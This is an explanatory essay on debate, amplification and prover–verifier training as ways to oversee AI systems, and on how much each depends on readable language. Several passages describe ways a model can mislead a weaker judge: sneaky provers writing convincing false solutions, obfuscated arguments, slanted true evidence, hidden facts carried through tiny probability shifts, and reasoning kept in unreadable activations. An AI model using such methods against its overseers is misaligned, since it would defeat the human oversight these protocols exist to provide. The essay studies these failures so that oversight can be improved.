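# Human-readable language as an unstated requirement of debate, amplification and prover–verifier training

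## What the three protocols require of a model's messages

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisors could not do themselves. Developers usually train AI systems on human judgement, by having a person demonstrate a task or score the system's attempt at it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the limits of this approach. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block with a robot gripper, and someone who could not make an oddly built robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for the person to find, and if a second system points out a supposed flaw, the person may be unable to tell whether the criticism is sound. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), oversight of such work has to stay reliable even when the overseer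 cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

Debate, amplification and prover–verifier games are proposed protocols in which a judge weaker than the AI system decides what to accept based on the system's messages: arguments, answers to subquestions, or worked solutions. The judge may be a person or a smaller program. Most versions assume that the system writes these messages in a language people read, usually English. But AI systems do not compute in English, and some never produce any, which raises the question of how much of each protocol would still work without it.

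These systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numerical settings that training adjusts bit by bit. In doing so, a network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read like text. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, produces the next word or piece of a word, and then repeats the process on the lengthened text. The intermediate steps it writes out on the way to an answer are called its chain of thought. Producing each word also involves computation in the activations, some of which may not appear in the written text. Researchers call intermediate reasoning that stays in the activations latent reasoning, or "neuralese".

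### The rules

In a debate, two AI agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday destination. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only a single line of argument, chosen by opponents who were each looking for the other's weakest point, rather than every consideration for or against the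 two places. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

Amplification, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), has no opponents. It starts with an overseer who cannot answer a hard question but can split it into subquestions. The holiday question, for example, might split into cost, weather and travel documents. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the overseer combines their answers into one. The model then trains to predict that combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. At the start, the model answers at random and the overseer can answer only easy questions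 alone. The model learns to answer those, the overseer uses its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the overseer chooses subquestions and combines the answers.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the third protocol, in which the judge is called the verifier. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A stronger prover earns reward whenever the verifier says yes, even wrongly, so it helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and tries to mislead the verifier when the true answer is no. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to language models solving school mathematics problems with known answers. One prover model plays both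 a helpful role, where it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky role, where it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do so. The verifier trains on solutions from both roles.

Prover–verifier training aims for checkability, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two properties. Completeness means that on every problem the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model class. Real networks achieve both only approximately. Neither property involves a human reader, so a program may be able to check a solution that is not legible, or understandable to a person. Kirchner and colleagues tested separately whether training for checkability also made solutions more legible. They also found that the training reduced accuracy somewhat,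 a loss known as the legibility tax.

### Four needs

The rules put four demands on a message, and the most basic is that the model must be able to produce it. A model may know an answer without being able to argue for it. Kirchner and colleagues give the example that people easily recognise faces but can hardly explain in words why a given face belongs to a given person. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and that a model may find it hard to turn such knowledge into deductive arguments.

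The judge must be able to check at least the last step. Irving and colleagues give an extreme example, a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference. Both accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique; Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. The judge's burden also differs between protocols, since an amplification overseer judges one combining step at a time, while the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game must assess a whole message at once.

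A rival must also be able to contest the message, because a judge who hears only what one system presents has little protection against being misled. In debate, the opponent contests it openly. In basic amplification, the overseer must do so through subquestions, though Irving and colleagues suggest training the questioner as an adversary that exposes inconsistencies. In prover–verifier training, the sneaky prover never replies to the helpful one but challenges it indirectly, by writing false solutions that resemble true ones to test whether the verifier can tell them apart.

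Finally, the message has to bear on the answer. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. Anil and colleagues prove that the link between message and answer breaks, even when messages are transmitted perfectly, if the prover has to settle on its strategy before the verifier does. Anything informative the prover sends then helps the verifier to say no when no is correct, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer, an outcome they call "flood-the-zone".

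Requiring a message to bear on the answer is weaker than requiring it to report how the model found the answer. Alice's remark about the passport is a reason against Bali whatever computation led her to make it. Most of the later discussion of unwritten reasoning depends on this difference.

English meets all four needs at once. A language model can write it before any debate training begins, and the judge already reads it. A rival can repeat a sentence and deny it in the same language. The words also have meanings that neither player chose, so a sentence about passports connects to a question about travel without anyone having to train the connection. Anil and colleagues list vectors of real numbers, discrete tokens, and an existing protocol "such as natural language" as options for a channel. Vectors can meet some of the needs without meeting them all. A prover network can produce vectors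 that bear on the answer, and a verifier network may learn to check them, but a person can't understand them. Someone who begins with English has no occasion to write the needs down because English already meets them.

Readable English is better thought of as a prerequisite for the protocols than as a solution to their main difficulties. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with feasible computation, even though every sentence in it may be readable. Buhl and colleagues point out that words also make it easy for a debater to use one term in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaims may miss the switch. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that even true statements can mislead through their framing.

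### Is the need for language unstated?

The original debate proposal states natural language as a goal, but its formal rules don't require it. Irving and colleagues write that "our eventual goal is natural language debate", and their conclusion calls debate a "proposal only" for that case. In the accompanying announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI expects the method to work best in the long term when agents talk in natural language. The language models of the time were not good enough, so the first experiment had agents reveal pixels to an image classifier. The formal rules draw statements from a set $S$ without restricting its members, and the accompanying theorem about how hard a question debate can settle requires only a judge that runs in reasonable time.

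The same paper stresses that "using debate does not restrict the structure of the agents". Irving and colleagues' comparison with Go suggests that this freedom concerns what happens inside an agent, not whether it needs language. The networks that learned Go have an architecture unrelated to the tree of possible Go moves, and debaters may likewise have any internal design, so that safe systems can compete with unsafe ones. Debaters must still make statements that a judge can assess.

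In their amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues come closest to mentioning language when they say that imitating the overseer on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. Kirchner and colleagues are explicit about prover–verifier training. The first limitation they list is that their method suits only domains that allow justifications in natural language.

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, all of them at the UK AI Security Institute, is a better test, because its purpose is to make assumptions explicit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument needs the following:

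- Low stakes: a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage.
- Exploration guarantees: evidence that the debaters are not avoiding well-rewarded strategies in order to keep training from reinforcing them.
- No obfuscated arguments: a debate protocol in which such arguments do not win. The protocol they have in mind also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the input probabilities do not change the outcome.
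- Good human input: human judgements, or simulations of them, that reward correct answers reliably enough.

A readable channel is not on the list, and the online version from UK AISI gives the same assumptions. For good human input, Buhl and colleagues propose evidence from trial debates, comparison with known answers in fields like mathematics, and checks for familiar human biases. This evidence all concerns judges who understand a claim and get it wrong, although readability could also fall under good human input, since a judge who cannot read a claim will not reliably reward true ones. Their worry about knowledge that resists deductive argument is more closely related, but it concerns what a model can argue for, and they take the language of the argument as given. They most likely omit readability because they imagine starting with a pre-trained model, for instance a large language model,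 which would already use English.

Newer theoretical work also focuses on problems other than readability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) has a human judge decide whether the transcript proves the answer, and criticizes earlier research for ignoring how a model learns the correct function. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies obfuscated arguments as the major obstacle that provably correct protocols have faced.

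### Three ways to lose plain language

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the possibility that a model may stop writing down its reasoning while still writing its answers. The rules of all three protocols would still apply, because none of them refers to the reasoning. A debate judge sees the question, the answers and the statements. An amplified model trains on pairs of questions and answers, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not work through a problem the way the overseer split it up. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can verify it while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

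In the prover–verifier experiment, however, the solution the verifier read was the prover's chain of thought. Without that text, the verifier would have had only a number to assess, and the prover would have had to write a justification separately. The first of the four needs raises the same question of whether a model that reasons in its activations can do this well, and the rules do not settle it.

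Without the written reasoning, a judge can no longer read what the model was working on before it answered, which is evidence the protocols' rules don't require. This loss matters most when the model has no rival. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In experiments it reviews, judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A rival might not need the written reasoning. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, which they think would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". They offer no experiment on this, and discovering a lie would help the judge only once the rival had explained it in a statement the judge could check.

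The messages may also reach the judge only through a translator, a trained component that turns the model's solution or its activations into readable form. Kirchner and colleagues suggest the mildest version, in which a second model rewrites a messy chain of thought as a well-written proof. The judge need not trust this translator much, because a competent verifier will reject the proof if the translator introduces a gap. The translation has to be answer-faithful, meaning that it keeps the model's final answer. A judge who wants to know why the model gave that answer also needs the translation to be reasoning-faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer, and checking the proof cannot establish that. Translation also makes messages harder to contest. If both debaters speak through translators, a false sentence may be a debater's lie or a translator's mistake, and the judge, who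 has to reward one debater and penalise the other, cannot tell which.

Some systems, such as a chess engine that produces only moves and numerical evaluations, have no language. A debate between two copies of the engine about where to go on holiday would stop at the opening answers. In amplification, the overseer could not put subquestions to the engine's copies, and in a prover–verifier game, the prover could not write a solution. The engine therefore lacks the statements, subanswers and solutions that the rules require, whereas a model that leaves its reasoning unwritten omits only something the rules never mention. The exception is a task that supplies its own messages and its own judge. In Go, a strong opponent exposes a bad move by playing against it, and a novice can read the winner from the final score. But a person who wants to know why the program preferred one move to another would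 still have no message to judge.

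## Debate with pixels and game moves instead of sentences

In the experiment in the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues had the debaters argue with single pixels instead of sentences. The pixels came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Only the debaters saw the image, so their information advantage over the judge represented a strong AI system's advantage in ability over its overseer.

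### A debate about a digit

The judge is an image classifier, a network that scores each possible label for an image. Before any debate, Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise digits from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen strokes. It received only the position and brightness of those pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. They then left the judge unchanged.

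At the start of each game, the experimenters assign one player to claim the true digit and the other to claim a false one. In a sample game from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims the image is a 6 and Bob claims it is a 5. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six. The judge then compares only its scores for 6 and 5, and Bob wins because 5 scores higher. Neither player can misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose the pixels that best fit the false label.

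A search program, rather than trained networks, played both sides. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and ran the judge to see how each would end. The results therefore reflect nearly the best possible play against a judge whose response to any sequence of moves the players can check in advance.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a label | Debate, liar does not commit |
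|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest player wins, averaged over who moves first. Moving second is an advantage. When the liar did not have to commit and the honest player moved first, the honest player won 51.0% of four-pixel debates, hardly better than the result with four random pixels.

Making the liar commit to a label in advance makes the honest player's task easier. A liar who hasn't committed wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the same few pixels must exclude all nine. To test commitment, the experimenters play nine games for each image, one per false label, and count the liar as winning if any of the nine lies succeeds. The honest player still has to beat every lie, but can use one set of pixels to tell a 4 from a 9 and another to tell a 4 from a 7. Irving and colleagues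 think this is why short debates can work at all, since a claim made in advance reduces the arguments that the other side has to cover.

### What the pixels replaced

Because the players don't communicate in English, the experimenters had to build three things into this game. First, the labels have fixed meanings, so neither player can start using "5" for something else mid-game. Second, the players cannot forge evidence, because the game copies each pixel from the image, which also ties every message to the question. Third, the judge has already learned to interpret that kind of evidence. A person looking at six scattered dots would probably not see a digit, but the judge is a classifier trained on 30,000 batches of 128 examples.

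The judge was trained on images already labelled with the correct digits. A judge who reads English learned to do so elsewhere, but a judge of pixels has to learn from labelled examples of the same task, and the hard questions for which people want debate have few or no such examples. Irving and colleagues did avoid training the judge together with the debaters, which they say would have assumed that the truth was known during the game.

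Pixels also make it harder to contest a message. A debater cannot deny a pixel, only reveal another, and because the rules allow only pixels from the pen strokes, no player can show that part of the image is empty. The liar's successes cluster on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because of the rule, since an honest player could disprove an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one, if the rules allowed it. A debater using English could say "there is no stroke here" without a special rule, but the pixel game's designers have to think of allowing that move.

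Irving and colleagues also designed a version of the game for people, in which the debaters argue in ordinary language. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the human judge does not. The debaters can also draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each may reveal one pixel per debate. Irving and colleagues wanted to test how people judge arguments before language models could take part. A human judge would also learn almost nothing from one pixel without a sentence explaining what it belongs to.

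Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the image shows a dog, replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. Usually no pixel needs to be revealed, because Bob could expose a false claim about a colour by revealing that pixel, and if he doesn't, he in effect concedes that Alice is right. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments to others.

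*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes a later, related game in which the debaters reveal no pixels to the judge. Two AI debaters see an image and defend rival answers to a question about it, and a "blind judge" decides from their sentences alone. The debaters are told to base their arguments on observations such as position, colour and size, and to rebut the points on which they disagree. If they disagree about a colour, the judge cannot check any part of the image to see which of them is right.

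### Why the theorem needs no sentences

Irving and colleagues' theoretical case for debate does not depend on language either. They replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can compute itself, a class known as P. If one agent may send it a message, it can also answer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class known as NP. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives the example of finding values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. The search may take very long, but once an agent supplies the values, the judge only has to substitute them into the formula and check the result.

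Now let a second agent reply. Alice wins if there is some message she can send such that, for every reply Bob can make, the judge still says yes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every problem in this class, there is a judge $H$ such that the answer to a question $q$ is yes exactly when

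$$\exists m_1\, \forall m_2\, \exists m_3 \cdots \;\text{ the judge } H \text{ says yes to } (q, m_1, m_2, m_3, \ldots).$$

The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every PSPACE question has this form. Alice picks the messages marked $\exists$ ("there is") and Bob picks those marked $\forall$ ("for every"). If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice does. The messages $m_1, m_2$ and so on are strings of bits that a program takes as input, and the proof doesn't require them to mean anything to a person.

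Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* goes further, arguing that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, because ordinary or quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical computer. An AI system's advantage over people more likely lies in what it has learned about the world.

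### Counting primes without words

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. At each step she must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob points to the half whose count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Bob points to |
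|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, and at the end tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 times 5, Alice loses. Putting the extra prime somewhere else wouldn't have helped her, because two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total. At least one half always contains an error, and Bob can follow it down to a single number. If she had started with six and counted truthfully, Bob would have had no error to find.

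A debate over the number of primes up to $2^n$ takes $n$ halvings, or about thirty for the primes up to a billion. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting them directly takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. The same procedure can check a long simulation, provided the simulation involves no chance. Alice states the result after the full run and after half of it, Bob says which half contains an error, and they keep halving the disputed part until it is a single step that the judge can compute.

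Each of Bob's messages is a single bit, "left" or "right". These messages work because everyone agrees in advance what the halves are, what a count means and how to test a number for primality. The debate therefore doesn't need sentences, but it does need a shared notation, which someone has to design for each kind of question. Bob must also be able to count, and he couldn't find the wrong half if the argument were obfuscated.

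### Letting the rules of Go judge

The rules of Go provide both the notation and the judge for a debate. To debate whether a position is a win for the first player, two agents play it out, and the judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score. As in the holiday debate, the judge sees only one line of play out of an enormous number, which is good evidence about the others only if both players are strong. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, as a debate model in which the rules of Go have replaced the human judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise treats such games as a prime example of a problem that the best existing methods solve by something interpretable as debate. It takes this as some evidence that debate could compete with other approaches on more kinds of tasks.

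Players can even argue about the limits of what the debate can show. Suppose a debate may last only 100 moves and Alice claims that the game will take too long to settle within that limit. She plays to delay while Bob tries to win quickly. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves. Otherwise, her admission of ignorance is justified. Irving and colleagues note that professional games of Go very rarely exceed 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones lasting more than $10^{47}$.

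Go is convenient because the players are arguing about the final score, which can be read off the board. An argument over a doctor's choice of treatment produces no such score. A finished game also doesn't show a person the reasons for a move, so teaching chess concepts to grandmasters took a different method.

### Debates over image features and patient records

Later researchers have applied debate to image classification, where the evidence is neither verbal nor part of a game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* credits Kovařík with using debate to train an image classifier in 2019. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) instead used debate to explain why an existing classifier made a particular prediction. Its players compete in a zero-sum game to present arguments that their opponents have missed.

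In a successor, *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), two agents argue for different labels using features that the classifier has extracted from the image. Each agent learns its own strategy for selecting features and keeps a private record of which ones support or attack a label. When one agent contributes a feature as an attack, the other may record it as support. The paper illustrates this with two people choosing a pizzeria. One objects that the pizza has pineapple on it, and the other, who likes pineapple, counts that as a reason to go. An exchange ends in agreement if both agents reach the same view of the label.

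Earlier systems of this kind assumed that agents share what Kori and colleagues call a "lingua franca", in which an argument that counts against a claim for one agent does so for all. Dropping this assumption suits image features, because nobody has fixed how they bear on a label, but it also removes a shared understanding that a judge of arguments in English can usually rely on. Kori and colleagues tested their method on two types of classifier and two datasets, and report that its explanations were more faithful to the classifiers than conventional ones that don't use argument. An explanation can be faithful in this sense even when the classifier is wrong about the image, so the result is about why a model gave an answer, not whether the answer was right.

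*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) comes closer to debate as a method of oversight. It uses hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record describes a patient's state with 44 measurements, and there are 25 possible treatments, each combining a dose of intravenous fluids with a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. Two agents argue for rival treatments by taking turns revealing measurements, six in total. The judge, a small network, sees those six values and decides which treatment they justify better.

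With six measurements picked at random, the judge preferred the right treatment 65% of the time. When agents trained through debate chose the six in support of the right treatment, its accuracy rose to nearly 90%. It was about 70% with six picked by SHAP, a standard method for ranking how much each input contributed to a model's decision. Sukovic and Radanovic also used the debates to train a program that prescribes treatment, rewarding it partly for patients' outcomes and partly for winning debates against a program trained on outcomes alone. The judge strongly favoured the new program's decisions, and the program's estimated performance was only slightly lower. Training with a judge that saw all 44 measurements produced programs that agreed with clinicians about equally often, though these performed somewhat better on outcomes as debate counted for more of the reward.

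No doctor judged these debates. The "right" treatment was whatever the clinician in the record had prescribed, and the judge had to distinguish it from a random alternative. Sukovic and Radanovic also acknowledge that a list of measurements is an easy case, and that finding clear and expressive arguments for other tasks is difficult.

### True evidence that misleads

Every pixel and measurement in these experiments is genuine, so the judge's remaining errors come from which ones it sees and how it interprets them. In the digit game, the liar still wins on about 11% of images in six-pixel games and 15% in four-pixel games. The theorem assumes a judge that an honest player can always convince. As far as the search program could tell, the classifier is not such a judge on those images, so playing more skilfully would not help the honest player.

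Sukovic and Radanovic tested selection directly by training adversaries to reveal true measurements that would lead the judge to the wrong treatment. Against an agent that had learned to gather evidence without an opponent, the adversary cut the judge's accuracy to 38%, worse than chance. Against agents trained through debate, accuracy stayed at about 85%. Part of the difference may come from the order of play, because the agent trained alone had to reveal its three measurements before the adversary revealed any, while the debate-trained agents took turns with the adversary. Even so, evidence that cannot be forged gave the judge little protection on its own, and most of the protection came from a debater trained against an opponent.

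An opposing debater helps less when the verdict is right but the evidence is slanted. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can win honestly while choosing, from the many true signs of danger, those that point to maintenance, and the opponent has no false claim to challenge.

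The paper's formal model contains no words, only bits and probabilities. The debaters argue about a long computation that involves chance. At each of $T$ steps, one debater reports the probability that the next bit will be 1. A cross-examiner may challenge the report, in which case the judge samples that step many times to see who is right. A debater that also wants to convey a hidden fact shifts every report by a small amount $\Delta$, up or down depending on that fact. The paper proves that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors, the debater wins almost exactly as often as it would without the shift. Meanwhile, the information in the judge's record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until there is nothing left to reveal. The theorem does not show whether a judge would notice this information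 or come to believe something false.

As a partial remedy, the paper lets the cross-examiner challenge the average deviation over the last $W$ steps as well as single reports. A debater whose shift is at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an unslanted debater defending a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. Catching shifts smaller than $1/(16d)$, which the original rules let through, requires a window longer than 256 steps, and a longer window takes the judge more work to audit.

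Both the digit game and the proof of the PSPACE theorem assume that the debaters know how the judge will react. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* drops that assumption. Its debaters know only a set of standards the judge might be applying, and they learn about the actual one from a single verdict per debate. The lack of language may matter most in this setting, since a model trained on human writing presumably starts with some idea of what persuades a reader but has no comparable guide to what persuades a judge of pixels or bits.

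One of the paper's examples has a single yes-or-no question and one-bit messages. The judge returns the true answer if the first debater sends the right bit, and otherwise returns whatever the second debater replies. If the second debater always echoes the first one's answer, the first may open with the wrong answer and the wrong bit, then win every round without discovering its mistake. This opening happens a quarter of the time if the first debater chooses at random. Rewarding the second debater for winning does not rule out echoing, because in the worst case the first debater's argument is irrefutable and every reply loses. Penalising the second debater only for losses it could have avoided rules out echoing and keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

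In another of its examples, competing debaters trained with the better reward still get half the answers wrong in the worst case, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) built a cooperative image classifier in which agents select visual symbols until they agree on a label. Using cooperation for oversight, though, assumes that both agents are trying to find the truth, and debate makes them opponents because that assumption may be false.

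If debaters learning from a perfect judge would make at most $d$ mistakes, then $k$ wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$, even when the debaters cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the number of mistakes stays close to $k$ over a long run. Debaters never see the correct answer, so they can't directly tell whether a verdict is wrong or reflects the judge's standard.

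## Amplification with questions written in symbols

The first amplification experiment also used no English. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network on five kinds of puzzle, writing every fact, question and answer in a vocabulary of roughly 10 to 30 symbols. A short hand-written program replaced the human overseer and split the questions into subquestions.

Each puzzle comes with a list of facts, such as which points in a network connect to which. The model reads the whole list, but the overseer doesn't. The overseer can ask the model a subquestion, which the model may get wrong, or look up a single fact, which is always correct. The table shows, in simplified form, how the program splits each puzzle and how many times the experimenters called the program during training.

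| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k moves? | Ask about half the moves, then the other half; add one move if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, defined as f(y, z)? | Ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all inputs matching `0**1**`? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |
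| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask how far y is from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

### One question from start to finish

In permutation powering, a rule $\sigma$ sends each of up to 64 items to an item in the same set, with no two sent to the same one. $\sigma^{k}(x)$ is the item reached by starting at $x$ and applying the rule $k$ times. Christiano and colleagues name each item with two letters from a to h, which gives 64 names. The four letters "cfah" mean that the rule sends item cf to item ah. They write $k$ in binary, so 13 becomes 1101.

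Take a small case with eight items, numbered here for convenience, in which the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 moves. The program splits such questions with two identities:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))).$$

To find where item 1 is after 13 moves, the program splits the moves into six, six and one. It queries the model for the position of item 1 after six moves, and the model outputs 3. It then queries the model for the position of item 3 after six moves, and the model outputs 5. For the last move, the program looks up where the rule sends item 5, finds 8, and returns 8. The model is then trained to give that answer directly, although nobody has checked that it is correct.

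Early in training, the model's answers about six moves are random, so the combined answer for 13 moves is usually wrong. But the program can work out two or three moves from looked-up facts alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the combined answers for four to seven moves become reliable, then those for eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program answers sample questions with the model's help, and the experimenters record each subquestion and answer.
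2. A second network learns from these records to imitate the program.
3. The imitator answers many more questions, again with the model's help.
4. The model trains on the imitator's combined answers.

Training starts with puzzles of size 8. The size goes up whenever the model predicts at least 85% of the combined answers, until it reaches 64.

Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised learning, which trains on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program for each puzzle. If a person did the splitting instead, that difference would decide whether the training was affordable, though Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many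 more calls.

### Someone had to know how to split the puzzles

Amplification could use questions written in symbols because people already understood the puzzles. Whoever wrote the program knew that 13 moves can be split into six, six and one. The shortest-path puzzle took more ingenuity. To find the first point on the way from x to y, the program asks the model that same question. It gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y. These steps don't make the question smaller, but repeated comparisons gradually improve the model's guesses. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

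Their example of such a task is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The overseer asks about usefulness, cost and risks, then splits usefulness into the needs of particular routes, likely capacity and common delays. Planners already have words for all of these. Suppose a model could detect a pattern in a network's layout that leads to chronic delays, but no planner has ever named the pattern. The overseer can ask how long the delays will be, but not whether the pattern is present. Training would then pull the model's answer about delays towards what she can work out from the questions she does know how to ask. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated model might eventually propose the subquestions itself, but the overseer would still have to understand a subquestion to know what to do with the answer.

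*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that she could, in principle, split the pattern itself into steps she understands. The argument relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the model's work are both computations, so there should be a version of the model's work in human-sized steps that is only polynomially longer. That can still be far too long. If the human version takes the square of the model's number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. A person could also check all of those steps without learning what the pattern was.

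### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) distinguishes knowing something through step-by-step reasoning from knowing it by generalising from many examples. Debate checks only step-by-step reasoning. An experienced physicist may be right to feel 90% sure how a ball on a string will move but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems like this one and found that a dishonest debater could often exploit this gap with an obfuscated argument.

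They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number more than 600 digits long. Quick tests can show that such a number has factors without finding any of them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but identifying a false one each time would amount to factoring the number, which nobody knows a feasible way to do. The dishonest debater keeps dividing whichever range is disputed. By the time a range is small enough for the judge to check, it almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater appears to be right.

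Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find the flaw therefore proves little. They had no similar reply for the physics problems, where a dishonest debater can choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

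If the finished argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks ten at random, the judge will find the flaw one time in a hundred. An honest argument of the same length would look nearly identical, since its steps would also pass and its opponent would also say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking all 1,000 steps would settle the matter, but the debate would then save no work.

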